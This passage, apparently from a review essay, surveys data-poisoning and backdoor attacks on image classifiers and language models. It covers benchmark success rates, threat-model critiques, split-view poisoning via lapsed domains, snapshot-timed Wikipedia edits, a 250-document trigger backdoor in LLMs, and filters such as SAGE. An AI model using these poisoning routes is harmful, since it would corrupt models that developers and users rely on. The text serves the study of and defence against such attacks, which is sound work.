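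The four older attacks had average success rates between 0.67% and 2.67%, and even these figures may overstate their effect. ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 misclassified about 5% to 7% of ordinary test pictures. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a given picture would get the attacker's label about 0.6% to 0.7% of the time without any poison. The polytope attack's average of 0.67% is no better than that. The highest average, 2.67% for the hidden-trigger backdoor, appears to be an error, because the published rates for the three networks (0%, 4% and 1%) average 1.67%.

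Training from scratch is a harsh test for methods designed for fine-tuning, so in the benchmark's second part the victim keeps the filters of a network trained on CIFAR-100 and trains only a new last layer, on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures that include 25 poison images. When the attacker had the same network as the victim, feature collision worked 22% of the time, the polytope attack 33%, and Bullseye, a later version of the polytope attack, 85%. When the victim used a different design, all three worked less than 10% of the time, with Bullseye at 8.5%. The paper's appendix gives somewhat lower figures for the first two attacks but the same figures for Bullseye.

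The gap between 85% and 8.5% depends on whether the attacker knows the victim's network. An attacker who doesn't can improve his chances by preparing the poison on several network designs at once. This raised feature collision's success on unfamiliar networks from 17% to 69%, but it required altering 250 images, which was a tenth of the training set and as many as a whole class contained.

### Gradient matching on the benchmark

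In the main reply to the benchmark, Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on the from-scratch test. The table gives their success rates in per cent.

| Attacker's surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one ResNet-18 | 45 | 36 | 8 | 29.67 |
| four ResNet-18s | 55 | 37 | 7 | 33.00 |
| two of each design | 49 | 38 | 35 | 40.67 |

Even the lowest average is more than ten times the best of the older attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues later ran the single-surrogate version and got an average of 26%. Their rates for ResNet-18 and VGG11 matched the original results, but their rate for MobileNetV2 was 25% instead of 36%.

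The reply partly supports the sceptics, though. Gradient matching had succeeded 90% of the time on a ResNet-18 in its creators' own set-up, with a bound of 16. On the benchmark, it succeeded half as often with one surrogate, and it rarely worked against VGG11 unless the attacker had included VGG11 among the surrogates.

The ranking of attacks is less clear on a harder dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained VGG16 networks from scratch on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, using 250 poison images. Bullseye, which had averaged 2.33% on CIFAR-10, succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 32% for gradient matching. With only 25 trials each, the difference between the two attacks could easily be due to chance, but Bullseye's increase from 2.33% is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. Test conditions can understate an attack's danger as well as overstate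 it, and failure on one benchmark is poor evidence that the attack will fail elsewhere.

Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many of the published methods are no practical threat, but that some recent ones should concern practitioners. Their benchmark results seem to me to support this conclusion only for practitioners whose training data an outsider can reach, because the benchmark assumes that access.

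### How much of the data an attacker can reach

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) questioned people who build these systems and concluded that research is "often too generous with the attacker". The study takes its figures on published attacks from *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey that Kathrin Grosse co-wrote.

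Between April and July 2023, the team used social media, personal contacts and professional discussion groups to recruit 271 people who worked with machine learning. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and anyone with several projects had to answer about just one of them. About half of the participants had models in production. A third worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees, and most of the companies had their headquarters in Europe or North America.

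Of these participants, 71.6% said no outsider could access their training data, and 6.6% said it was public. But private datasets often contain public material, so Grosse and colleagues also asked what share of the training data came from public sources. They compared the answers with the shares that published attacks alter. They use "poisoning" to mean attacks that lower accuracy in general, and they class targeted attacks as backdoors.

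| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that alter this share | Backdoor papers that alter this share | Practitioners who take this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 30.3% |
| under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
| over 30% | 3 | – | under 30.3% |

The last two percentages are estimates, because the answer options did not match these ranges, and about a fifth of participants skipped the question. Most papers fall in the 10–30% range, which was the least common among practitioners.

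That mismatch is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack that needs 20% of the data is also possible against a company that takes half of its data from the web. The last two rows together include up to about 40% of participants, who use enough public data for such an attack in principle. The better reason for doubt is that an attacker controls only a small part of the public data. Grosse and colleagues did not measure that part, so their figures are an upper limit on what an outsider could alter through public sources.

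Schwarzschild and colleagues made a small attempt to measure how much of a dataset one source could supply. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 pictures, for frogs, and 14, for dogs, so someone who controlled one source could poison roughly a tenth of a class. In a collection with 1,000 equal classes, that is 0.01% of the data. Gradient matching needed five to ten times as much on ImageNet. However, an attacker could use more than one website, and web-scale collections may offer other ways to insert poisoned images.

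A poison budget that is small for the whole dataset can be a large share of one class. The targeted clean-label attacks poison at most 1% of the dataset, so the criticism of 10–30% budgets seems not to apply to them, but they draw that poison from one class, and the AutoML test with the otter used nearly every Labrador image. The questionnaire covered the training set as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of one class an outsider could supply.

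The survey is also limited as evidence about CNNs, because many of the participants were probably not training image classifiers on photographs. More than half said that each item in their data had at most 1,000 features (input values), while even a tiny CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The answers are also self-reported, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be higher, because practitioners can only describe the channels they know about.

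One answer supports the argument about untrusted trainers. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned models they got from third parties, and anyone who can corrupt such a model doesn't need to tamper with the data.

### The exact picture

Cinà and colleagues object that in a targeted attack, the attacker usually has to know in advance the exact picture that the model will later misread. They found that earlier work had not stated this assumption explicitly, although some attacks depend on it. Poison made for one picture of a bird may not work on a picture of another bird, or even on another photograph of the same bird.

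In the suitcase example from *Witches' Brew*, the attacker photographs his bag, prepares poison for that photograph and waits for the security system to be trained on the poison. The difficulty is that the system takes its own picture at the airport, with the bag at another angle and perhaps half hidden behind someone else's.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a simple version of this by flipping the target into its mirror image after preparing the poison. The success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%, and that of the polytope attack from 88% to 40%. They had trained these networks without flips, so the networks had never learned to treat a picture and its mirror image alike. The test may exaggerate how much a flip weakens the attacks against victims who use standard augmentation. But a flip is also a much more regular change than those a bag undergoes on a conveyor belt.

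An attacker could prepare for several pictures at once. Geiping and colleagues formulate their attack for any number of target images and say that the single target in their main experiments is not a general limitation. Photographing the bag from twenty angles would be easy, but matching the gradients for all twenty photographs is harder. The Fawkes cloaks have less of this problem, and in the commercial tests the robust ones worked on new photographs. The glasses in the Berkeley backdoor attack also worked on new photographs, at least for some people and angles.

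Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, object to attacks that require control of the entire training set. Their example is a clean-label attack by Feng and colleagues that lowers a model's accuracy by slightly altering every picture. An outsider could hardly do that to a company's collection, but the assumption of full control is reasonable for owners who alter their own pictures to make them unlearnable.

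The article also objects that simple attacks take little computation but are easier to defend against, while attacks that are hard to spot may take too much computation for large networks. Gradient matching has weakened this objection, since it needed less than four GPU hours for ImageNet.

### Why test the worst case?

Researchers have a good answer to the charge that they assume too strong an attacker. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues describe tests with an all-knowing attacker as particularly helpful for evaluating defences. A defence that stops someone who knows the network, the data and the training procedure should also stop someone who knows less. Good results against a weak attacker may only reflect the weakness of the attack.

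Cropping and flipping images seemed to protect against gradient matching until the attacker prepared for them. Cinà and colleagues argue more generally that an attacker's ignorance of the defence can add some protection but shouldn't be the main protection.

The answer justifies doing the experiments, but not treating their success rates as a customer's risk. A 90% success rate means that the attack usually works once the attacker has the right surrogate model, enough pictures in the right class and the exact target. The customer's risk also depends on how likely an attacker is to get all of those, and on whether he would think the attack worth the effort.

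Cinà and colleagues defend worst-case analysis, but they also ask for studies in which the attacker knows less, controls only a small share of the data and faces a defender who reacts. They still take the threat seriously, and they cite several cases of what they regard as poisoning outside the laboratory.

### Attackers with cheaper means

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2022 paper for which Apruzzese and colleagues brought together people from universities and industry, considers whether an attacker would bother with an elaborate attack. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to attack a real system. Their argument is largely economic. An attacker compares an attack's cost with its return, and has no reason to build an elaborate one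 if a crude trick gets past the system.

*Poison Frogs*, the polytope attack, *MetaPoison* and gradient matching all compute gradients, so the argument applies to clean-label research as a whole, but much less to poisoning in general. The spammers' dictionaries and the Berkeley group's five copies of a photograph with a false name needed no gradients. If attackers prefer simple tools, a company that collects pictures should probably worry about false labels before invisible changes to pixels.

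People who study deployed systems had already raised related doubts. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) pointed out that attackers have methods other than specially altered inputs, and that it was unclear how the usual academic assumptions applied to image models in use. Replying to the New York backdoor paper in 2017, Hyrum Anderson accepted that the attack was possible but questioned whether anyone could easily carry it out.

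Two later papers, both about evasion, take up the argument. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same strategy by trial and error, making random changes to a file, keeping the ones that worked best and trying again. This is plausible for evasion because each trial only means running the file through a detector.

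Trying random changes to a poison image is impractical for clean-label poisoning, because the attacker would have to retrain a surrogate network after each change to see whether the target's label had changed, and there are thousands of pixels to adjust. He more or less has to compute gradients instead. That has become easier since Geiping and colleagues published their code, which an attacker can use with a trained network he downloads. Access to the victim's data looks like the bigger obstacle.

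*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the sceptical argument for systems that detect intruders in computer networks. Citing Apruzzese and colleagues, it says there is no concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade such a system. Outsiders cannot see a deployed model's gradients and usually cannot send it queries, so the paper concludes that expensive defences against gradient-based attacks bring these systems little benefit. Lack of access to the model matters less for poisoning, because the attacker works on a surrogate model and doesn't need the victim's gradients.

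The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence against targeted poisoning than against evasion. A successful targeted attack leaves the model's accuracy intact and produces one wrong answer, such as labeling an otter a dog. That looks like any other mistake, so few owners would search their training data for the cause.

### What companies said they feared

Researchers often cite a Microsoft-led survey of 28 organisations (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) to counter the claim that attackers have better options than poisoning. The organisations were more worried about poisoning than about any other attack on machine learning, including evasion and model theft. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention the result in the first lines of their paper, and both Geiping and colleagues and Cinà and colleagues use it to explain why poisoning matters.

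The ranking records the worries of only 28 organisations and does not measure the danger itself. It is also compatible with the sceptics' view, because a company can regard poisoning as the most serious attack, hard to discover and expensive to repair, and still think it unlikely. Grosse and colleagues had nearly ten times as many participants, most of whom said that outsiders could not access their training data, but this answer does not show how worried they were about poisoning.

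Kumar and colleagues published their survey before *Witches' Brew* appeared, so the companies they surveyed cannot have been reacting to gradient matching or its results on ImageNet.

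## Whether an attacker can get enough poison into the training data

Nearly every experiment described so far began with the poison already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note that hundreds of papers assume this, and ask whether an attacker could get the poison there. Their co-author Hyrum Anderson was the early sceptic about the New York backdoor attack.

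### Where the pictures come from

The simplest way for an attacker to get pictures into the training data is to upload them. Many companies train on their users' files, and Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that they often have nothing to stop a malicious user from contributing. Anyone with an account controls a few of the pictures. A company that passes them to a cloud service can look at every picture and perhaps trace it to an account, but a carefully altered picture looks like the rest. If users also tag their own pictures, the attacker can write false labels.

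Whoever runs a website controls the pictures that other people collect from it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe an attacker who leaves poison on the web and waits for someone to collect it. A cloud customer who collects pictures from the web has the files and can record their addresses, but she can't tell whether a site's owner changed a picture the day before she downloaded it.

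A company that buys a dataset, or pays contractors to label one, can't see who took the pictures or chose the labels unless the supplier keeps records. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) mentions contractors as a possible way into the data used for fine-tuning language models, but adds that researchers have studied this route less than the web. Honest labellers give little protection against clean-label poison, which consists of images with altered pixels but correct labels. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such images.

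An insider, like the one in the Berkeley study's door-lock example, controls any files his employer lets him edit. The cloud service receives an ordinary upload from an ordinary account, so the customer would have to find the change in her own records. Most practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey thought their training data was closed to outsiders, but that doesn't rule out an insider. An outsider who broke into the company's storage could do the same damage. Lu and colleagues consider this less realistic than adding new pictures to the collection.

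Customers can inspect least when the provider has pretrained the network, because the provider chose the training data and customers can usually only query the resulting model. If some of that data came from the web, outsiders may have controlled part of it without the provider's knowledge. Customers can't find this poison by checking their own images, because it is in the provider's data.

### Pictures behind lapsed web addresses

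Many of the largest image collections are published as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M lists about 400 million addresses and COYO-700M lists 747 million, each with a caption for the picture. Publishing only the addresses saves storage and avoids problems with copyright and privacy. Users download the pictures themselves, sometimes years after the list was compiled.

The weakness is that a web domain lapses if its owner stops paying for it. Someone else can then register the name and decide what appears at every address under it. Anyone who downloads the collection afterwards gets the new owner's pictures with the old captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the collection's compiler and its later users see different pictures at the same address.

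The attacker can't change the captions, but he can put a picture of a fish under a caption about a dog, which in effect gives the picture a false label. As long as nobody checks the pictures, he doesn't need the clean-label methods. People can check only a small sample, because there are hundreds of millions of pictures.

Carlini and colleagues checked which domains in ten collections had lapsed and what they would cost. They estimate that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. The table shows how much of each collection an attacker could have controlled for $1,000. The percentages in the fourth column are lower bounds, and the last column gives those percentages multiplied by the size of each collection.

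| Collection | Pictures listed | On lapsed domains | Available for $1,000 | Number of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | about 190 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | about 600 |
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | about 4,400 |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | about 200,000 |
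| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | about 750,000 |

The first three collections label each face with a person's name, so they most resemble the data a CNN classifier learns from. Older lists tend to have more lapsed domains, but a new list can be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

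This attack only affects people who download the pictures after the domain changes hands. To find out how many do, the team bought six lapsed domains for each collection, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. In six months they counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for signs that somebody had already used the method, and found nothing that looked malicious. The closest match was a domain in CC-3M whose new owner was showing an advertisement in place of the pictures.

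### Snapshots taken at predictable times

The second weakness affects collections that anyone can edit, mainly Wikipedia. People who train models on Wikipedia use its official snapshots, which followed a predictable schedule. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a harmful edit made at a random time is unlikely to be in a snapshot. But if an attacker makes the edit just before a snapshot, it stays in that copy permanently, even if an editor soon removes it from the site.

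Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have got harmful edits into 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia. For the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2%. They calculated these figures from the public record of past edits and made no edits themselves. They expect rate limits on editing and bans on suspicious addresses to keep a real attacker well below these figures. The weakness matters most for language models, though some image lists also include pictures from Wikipedia articles.

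### The fixes, and who adopted them

To prevent split-view poisoning, the people who compile a collection can publish a hash of each picture along with its address. The user's software then discards any picture that doesn't match its hash. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the collections added hashes, including LAION-400M and CC-3M. The team also gave img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged, an option to check the hashes. COYO-700M wasn't among the six, and three collections published in 2023, after the paper first appeared, had no hashes either.

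PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but most of the popular programs for downloading these datasets ignored them. Users also have a reason not to check hashes, because a hash changes completely if a website resizes a picture or saves it in a different format. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Requiring a match would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep these pictures, but an attacker can alter a poison image until it matches that fingerprint too.

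Hashes also don't help if the picture was already poisoned when the compiler first saw it. An attacker can still post altered pictures on his own website and wait, though he can't be sure that anyone will collect them. Buying a lapsed domain removes that uncertainty, because the domain's addresses are already on the list.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot until trusted editors have time to correct it. They estimate that a day's delay would let editors catch 90% of harmful edits, up from 50%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini's team reports no change to the snapshots.

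### Is 0.01% enough?

A budget of 0.01% is very small compared with those in most CNN experiments. Gradient matching used 0.05% to 0.1% of ImageNet, and the MetaPoison test on Google's AutoML used 0.5% of CIFAR-10. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of image backdoors, tested budgets from 0.5% to 2% and treated that range as low. But 0.01% of LAION-400M is about 40,000 images, while gradient matching altered only about 600 in ImageNet. So $60 buys far too little poison if an attack's success depends on the share of the data poisoned, but may buy more than enough if it depends on the number of poison images.

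Carlini and colleagues take the 0.01% figure from earlier work on a different kind of model. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP-type models, which learn from captioned pictures. Such a model has one network for pictures (here ResNet-50, a CNN) and another for text. Training adjusts both so that a picture and its caption have similar features. To classify a new picture, the model compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and chooses the closest.

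For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis added copies of the target picture with captions that named the wrong thing. Three such pairs among the 3 million in CC-3M (0.0001%) were enough to make the model give the target the attacker's label, one of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. For a backdoor, they put a small patch on 300 pictures, or 0.01% of the collection, and the backdoor worked about half the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not measurably fall.

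Carlini and Terzis contrast these budgets with the roughly 1% that clean-label attacks on ordinary classifiers had needed. Much of the difference probably arises because the attacker in their experiments also writes the captions. Ordinary CNNs also need little poison when the attacker can use false labels. The Berkeley group's simplest attack needed five poison images, or less than 0.001% of the collection.

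An attacker who buys lapsed domains can replace the pictures but not their captions, and Carlini and colleagues tested whether this weakens the attack. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced only pictures from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. With 1,000 replacements, or 0.00025% of the collection, the trained model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. They trained only one model and tried ten labels, so the true rate could be quite different. The model also used a vision transformer instead of a CNN to process images.

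Few cloud customers would train on 400 million pictures themselves, so poison in a collection of that size would more likely reach them through a network that the provider or a stranger had trained on it. Carlini and Terzis tested something similar by using a poisoned network's features to train a new last layer on 50,000 clean ImageNet pictures. The targeted attack carried over whenever it had worked on the original model, but the backdoor sometimes didn't. Similarly, in the New York group's experiment with Swedish signs, some of the backdoor's effect survived new training on clean pictures.

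### Two hundred and fifty documents

The clearest evidence that the number of poison examples matters comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so the largest of these were trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

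The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250, whatever the size of the model. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the attack had required the same share of poisoned text in both, the larger model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public language model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's commercial service, where the customer uploads the data and the provider does the training.

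A large dataset does not give the protection people expect if an attacker needs a fixed number of poison images rather than a fixed share of the data. If the attacker needs 0.1% of the data, a collection of a billion pictures is far safer than one of a million, because it takes a million poison images instead of a thousand. But if 250 are enough for either collection, the larger one is the easier target because it draws on more websites and contributors.

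Souly and colleagues caution that they tested simple backdoors, and that a more complicated behaviour might take more poison. The models they poisoned from scratch did not go through the further training that developers use to make a language model safe and helpful. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

### Does the count matter for image classifiers?

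In the closest test on images, Carlini and Terzis kept the number of pictures with the patch at 300 and varied the size of the collection from 50,000 to 3 million. The share of poison fell from 0.6% to 0.01%, but the backdoor stayed about equally strong. With 75 patched pictures, the backdoor did not weaken until the collection grew beyond a million, and it was weaker at 2 and 3 million. Larger networks were easier to poison. A network with 1 million weights never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million always did.

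We would expect this from how a backdoor forms. Each poison image appears once per pass through the data, however many clean images there are, and clean images without the trigger do little to weaken the backdoor.

Targeted poisoning may work differently, because clean pictures that resemble the target pull the network back towards the right answer, and a larger collection has more of them. Carlini and Terzis's results weakly support this. Three poison pairs among 3 million worked 40% of the time, while 15 among 15 million, the same share, worked only 20% of the time. However, they conclude that the larger collection isn't much harder to poison. The two collections also differ in other ways, and with 32 trained models per test, chance could explain some of the gap.

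Experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues also suggest that the number of poison images matters. The researchers enlarged the dataset while keeping 1% of it poisoned, which raised the number of poison images from 5 to 500. The clean-label backdoor improved, but the polytope attack, which targets a single picture, did worse. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) also describes an attack that did better on larger sets at every fixed percentage, although none of its sets had more than 1,000 pictures.

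In experiments on smaller image collections, even a few poisoned pictures can be a large share of the data. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) reports a 91.8% success rate on a ResNet-18 with 50 patched pictures, which the attacker chose because they were close to the decision boundary. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) reports 95.4% with 30 pictures in a small set of faces.

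| Attack | Poison images | Training pictures | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, false captions, CC-3M | 3 | 3 million | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Targeted, replaced pictures, LAION-400M | 1,000 | 400 million | 0.00025% | 60% |
| Backdoor, false captions, CC-3M | 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 50% |
| Gradient matching, ImageNet | about 600 | 1.3 million | 0.05% | 80% |
| Backdoor, chosen pictures, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 50,000 | 0.1% | 91.8% |
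| Backdoor, camouflaged pictures, faces | 30 | 4,921 | 0.61% | 95.4% |

The poisoned shares of the training data in the table differ by a factor of about 6,000, and the numbers of poisoned examples by a factor of about 330. The attacks are too different to compare strictly, but the number seems to be the better guide to how much work an attacker has to do. Unlike the 250 documents, though, the number needed isn't constant. According to *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), poisoning less than 1% of the training data generally failed on its models. Even at 1%, which is 500 pictures in CIFAR-10, some attacks succeeded only 40% to 70% of the time. Some of those attacks use far subtler triggers than a patch, such as slightly warping the whole picture.

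A theoretical argument suggests that an attacker must poison a certain share of the training data, rather than a fixed number of examples, at least when the victim uses a defence. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, the best possible defence for a training set of N examples can withstand a number of poison examples roughly proportional to N/n. The number an attacker needs would then grow with the dataset. They prove this only for simplified tasks, and they assume a very strong attacker who can remove clean examples as well as add poisoned ones.

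The defence that comes close to this limit splits the data into separate parts, trains a network on each, and decides by a vote among their predictions. Each poison image can then corrupt only one vote. If a network needs 500 pictures to learn a task, a collection of 5 million is enough to train 10,000 networks, and 250 poison images would rarely change the outcome. But training 10,000 networks is expensive, and each one learns from very little data. Souly and colleagues trained single models without any such defence, so the two results don't conflict.

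A customer with 2,000 pictures could have only four voters on such a task, and two poison images could be enough to tie the vote. An attacker doesn't need to control much of the web to poison her training data. In *Poison Frogs*, one altered picture among 1,801 was enough for the attack to succeed when the victim retrained only the last layer, and a user with a single account could upload that picture.

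## Whether poisoning can be detected, removed or ruled out

Someone who collects pictures from strangers can't keep every attacker out, and one altered picture may be enough to poison a small training set. She can search the pictures for poison before training, or limit how much each one can influence the network. After training, she can examine the network and try to repair it. Most of these defences rely on an assumption about what poison looks like, and an attack that violates the assumption usually succeeds.

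### Searching the training pictures

Filters detect pictures whose features differ from those of the rest of their class. In the simplest outlier test, the victim averages the features of each class and discards the pictures furthest from the average. This should work well against feature collision, because a picture of a dog with the features of a fish lies far from the other dogs.

Deep k-NN, a nearest-neighbour filter, compares each picture's label with the labels of the pictures closest to it in feature space. It discards a picture labelled "dog" if most of its neighbours are labelled "fish". This relies on the neighbours' labels being correct, which they are in a clean-label attack but may not be if the attacker can also write labels.

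Two methods for detecting backdoors rely on the poison images sharing a trigger. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and discards the images furthest along it. Suppose the clean images in a class have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the trigger shifts the features of 10% of the class by 10 units in one direction. The variance in that direction rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9, to 10, so it stands out. A trigger that shifts the features by only 1 unit adds 0.09, which is easy to miss. Activation clustering splits the images in each class into two groups by their features and treats the smaller group as poison. It fails when the features of the poison images overlap with those of the clean ones.

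Poison images made by gradient matching mix with the clean ones. Geiping and colleagues altered 4% of CIFAR-10, or 2,000 pictures, and then ran an outlier filter. When the filter discarded 500 pictures, an average of 248 over six runs were poison, compared with the 200 that random picking would have caught. When it discarded 1,000, it caught 467, compared with 400 for random picking.

The test was difficult for the filter, though. The figures for random picking imply that 40% of the pictures in the filtered class were poisoned, and such a large group can hardly count as outliers. The filter might have detected a smaller number of poisoned pictures more easily.

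Yaseen, Aadil and Sargsyan (2020), in *Preventing Clean Label Poisoning using Gaussian Mixture Loss*, trained a network to gather each class's features into a round cluster, to make outliers easier to recognise. This separated feature-collision poison from clean handwritten digits, but their CIFAR-10 network did not converge, so the method is largely untested on photographs.

### Twenty-two verified pictures

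Han and colleagues report much better results with SAGE, a filter that starts from a few images an expert has already identified as clean or poison. The main experiments on CIFAR-10 used 22 such images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poison ones.

SAGE computes features with a network trained on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, which the attacker has not poisoned. It then gives every other training picture a score:

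score = (sum of e^(τs) over the verified poison images) / (sum of e^(τs) over all the verified pictures)

Here, s is the cosine similarity between the features of the two pictures, and τ sets how much more the closest matches count. SAGE discards a picture if its score is 0.5 or more.

Suppose τ is 10. If a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both verified poison images and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones, the poison images contribute 2 × e⁹, or about 16,200, and the clean ones 20 × e⁵, or about 3,000. The score is 0.84, so SAGE discards the picture. If its similarity to the poison images were 0.6, the score would be 0.21, and SAGE would keep the picture.

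Han and colleagues tested the SAGE filter against feature collision, Bullseye and gradient matching attacks, with 500 poison images each time. It found at least 480 of them on average in every setting and discarded less than 2% of the training set. Afterwards the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials. The table compares SAGE with other filters against gradient matching with a perturbation bound of 16. EPIC discards pictures whose gradients are unlike those of others, and Meta-Sift ranks pictures by how likely they are to be clean. The fourth column shows how many poison images someone would find by discarding the same number of pictures at random.

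| Filter | Pictures discarded | Poison images found | Found at random | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 9 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 2 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 10 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 202 | 5% | 87.9% |

EPIC discarded 40% of the training set and found fewer than a third as many poison images as random picking would have.

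The drop in attack success is weaker evidence for SAGE than the number of poison images found. Deep k-NN left 461 of the 500 poison images in place, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10%. It seems unlikely that the 39 images it removed accounted for most of the attack's effect. Accuracy also fell by about 5 points, although Deep k-NN had discarded only 225 of the 50,000 images, which should have made almost no difference. Some other change in training after filtering may have weakened the attack by itself.

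SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poison images. Bullseye's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, but with 20 trials that means two successes instead of six, which could be chance.

It also left much of the threat from clean-label backdoors in place. Han and colleagues tested four of these attacks, again with 500 poison images. Narcissus computes a trigger that strongly suggests the target class, while the three "Wicked" attacks use ordinary triggers but carefully choose which images to poison. The table shows the percentage of the time each trigger still worked. SPECTRE is a refined version of spectral signatures, and FLARE is a clustering method that uses all the layers of the network.

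| Backdoor | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90 | 89 | 90 | 7 | 27 |
| Wicked-Blended | 94 | 94 | 56 | 10 | 46 |
| Wicked-SIG | 94 | 94 | 76 | 7 | 34 |

Activation clustering almost eliminated one backdoor but had almost no effect on the other three. FLARE had the best results overall, but networks trained on the data it left classified only 46% to 55% of ordinary pictures correctly. SAGE kept accuracy at 93% or more. A trigger that works 27% of the time is still useful to an attacker who can show it repeatedly.

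The biggest practical difficulty with SAGE is finding the first two poison images. If 1% of a collection is poison, an expert who recognises every poison image has to inspect 200 random pictures to find two on average. If he misses 86% of them, as professional annotators did in a test that Han and colleagues cite, he has to inspect about 1,400. SAGE is therefore likely to be most useful after an incident, when an investigation has already traced some of the poison. The verified clean pictures also have to cover the classes evenly. In another test, choosing them at random increased the number of clean pictures wrongly discarded from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200.

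Nobody in these experiments deliberately tried to evade SAGE. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poison images less alike, so that two of them reveal little about the rest. This would probably make each image less effective, but the researchers did not measure by how much.

### Looking for a trigger in a finished network

Someone who downloads a trained network cannot search its training images for poisoned ones. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, therefore restricted TrojAI, its multi-year programme on backdoors, mainly to methods that examine finished models. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and NIST tested them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) gives the final results.

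The most successful approach was to reconstruct the trigger, an idea from a 2019 method called Neural Cleanse. For each class, the computer looks for a small patch that makes the network assign that class to almost any picture. It can write the altered picture as

(1 − m) × original picture + m × pattern

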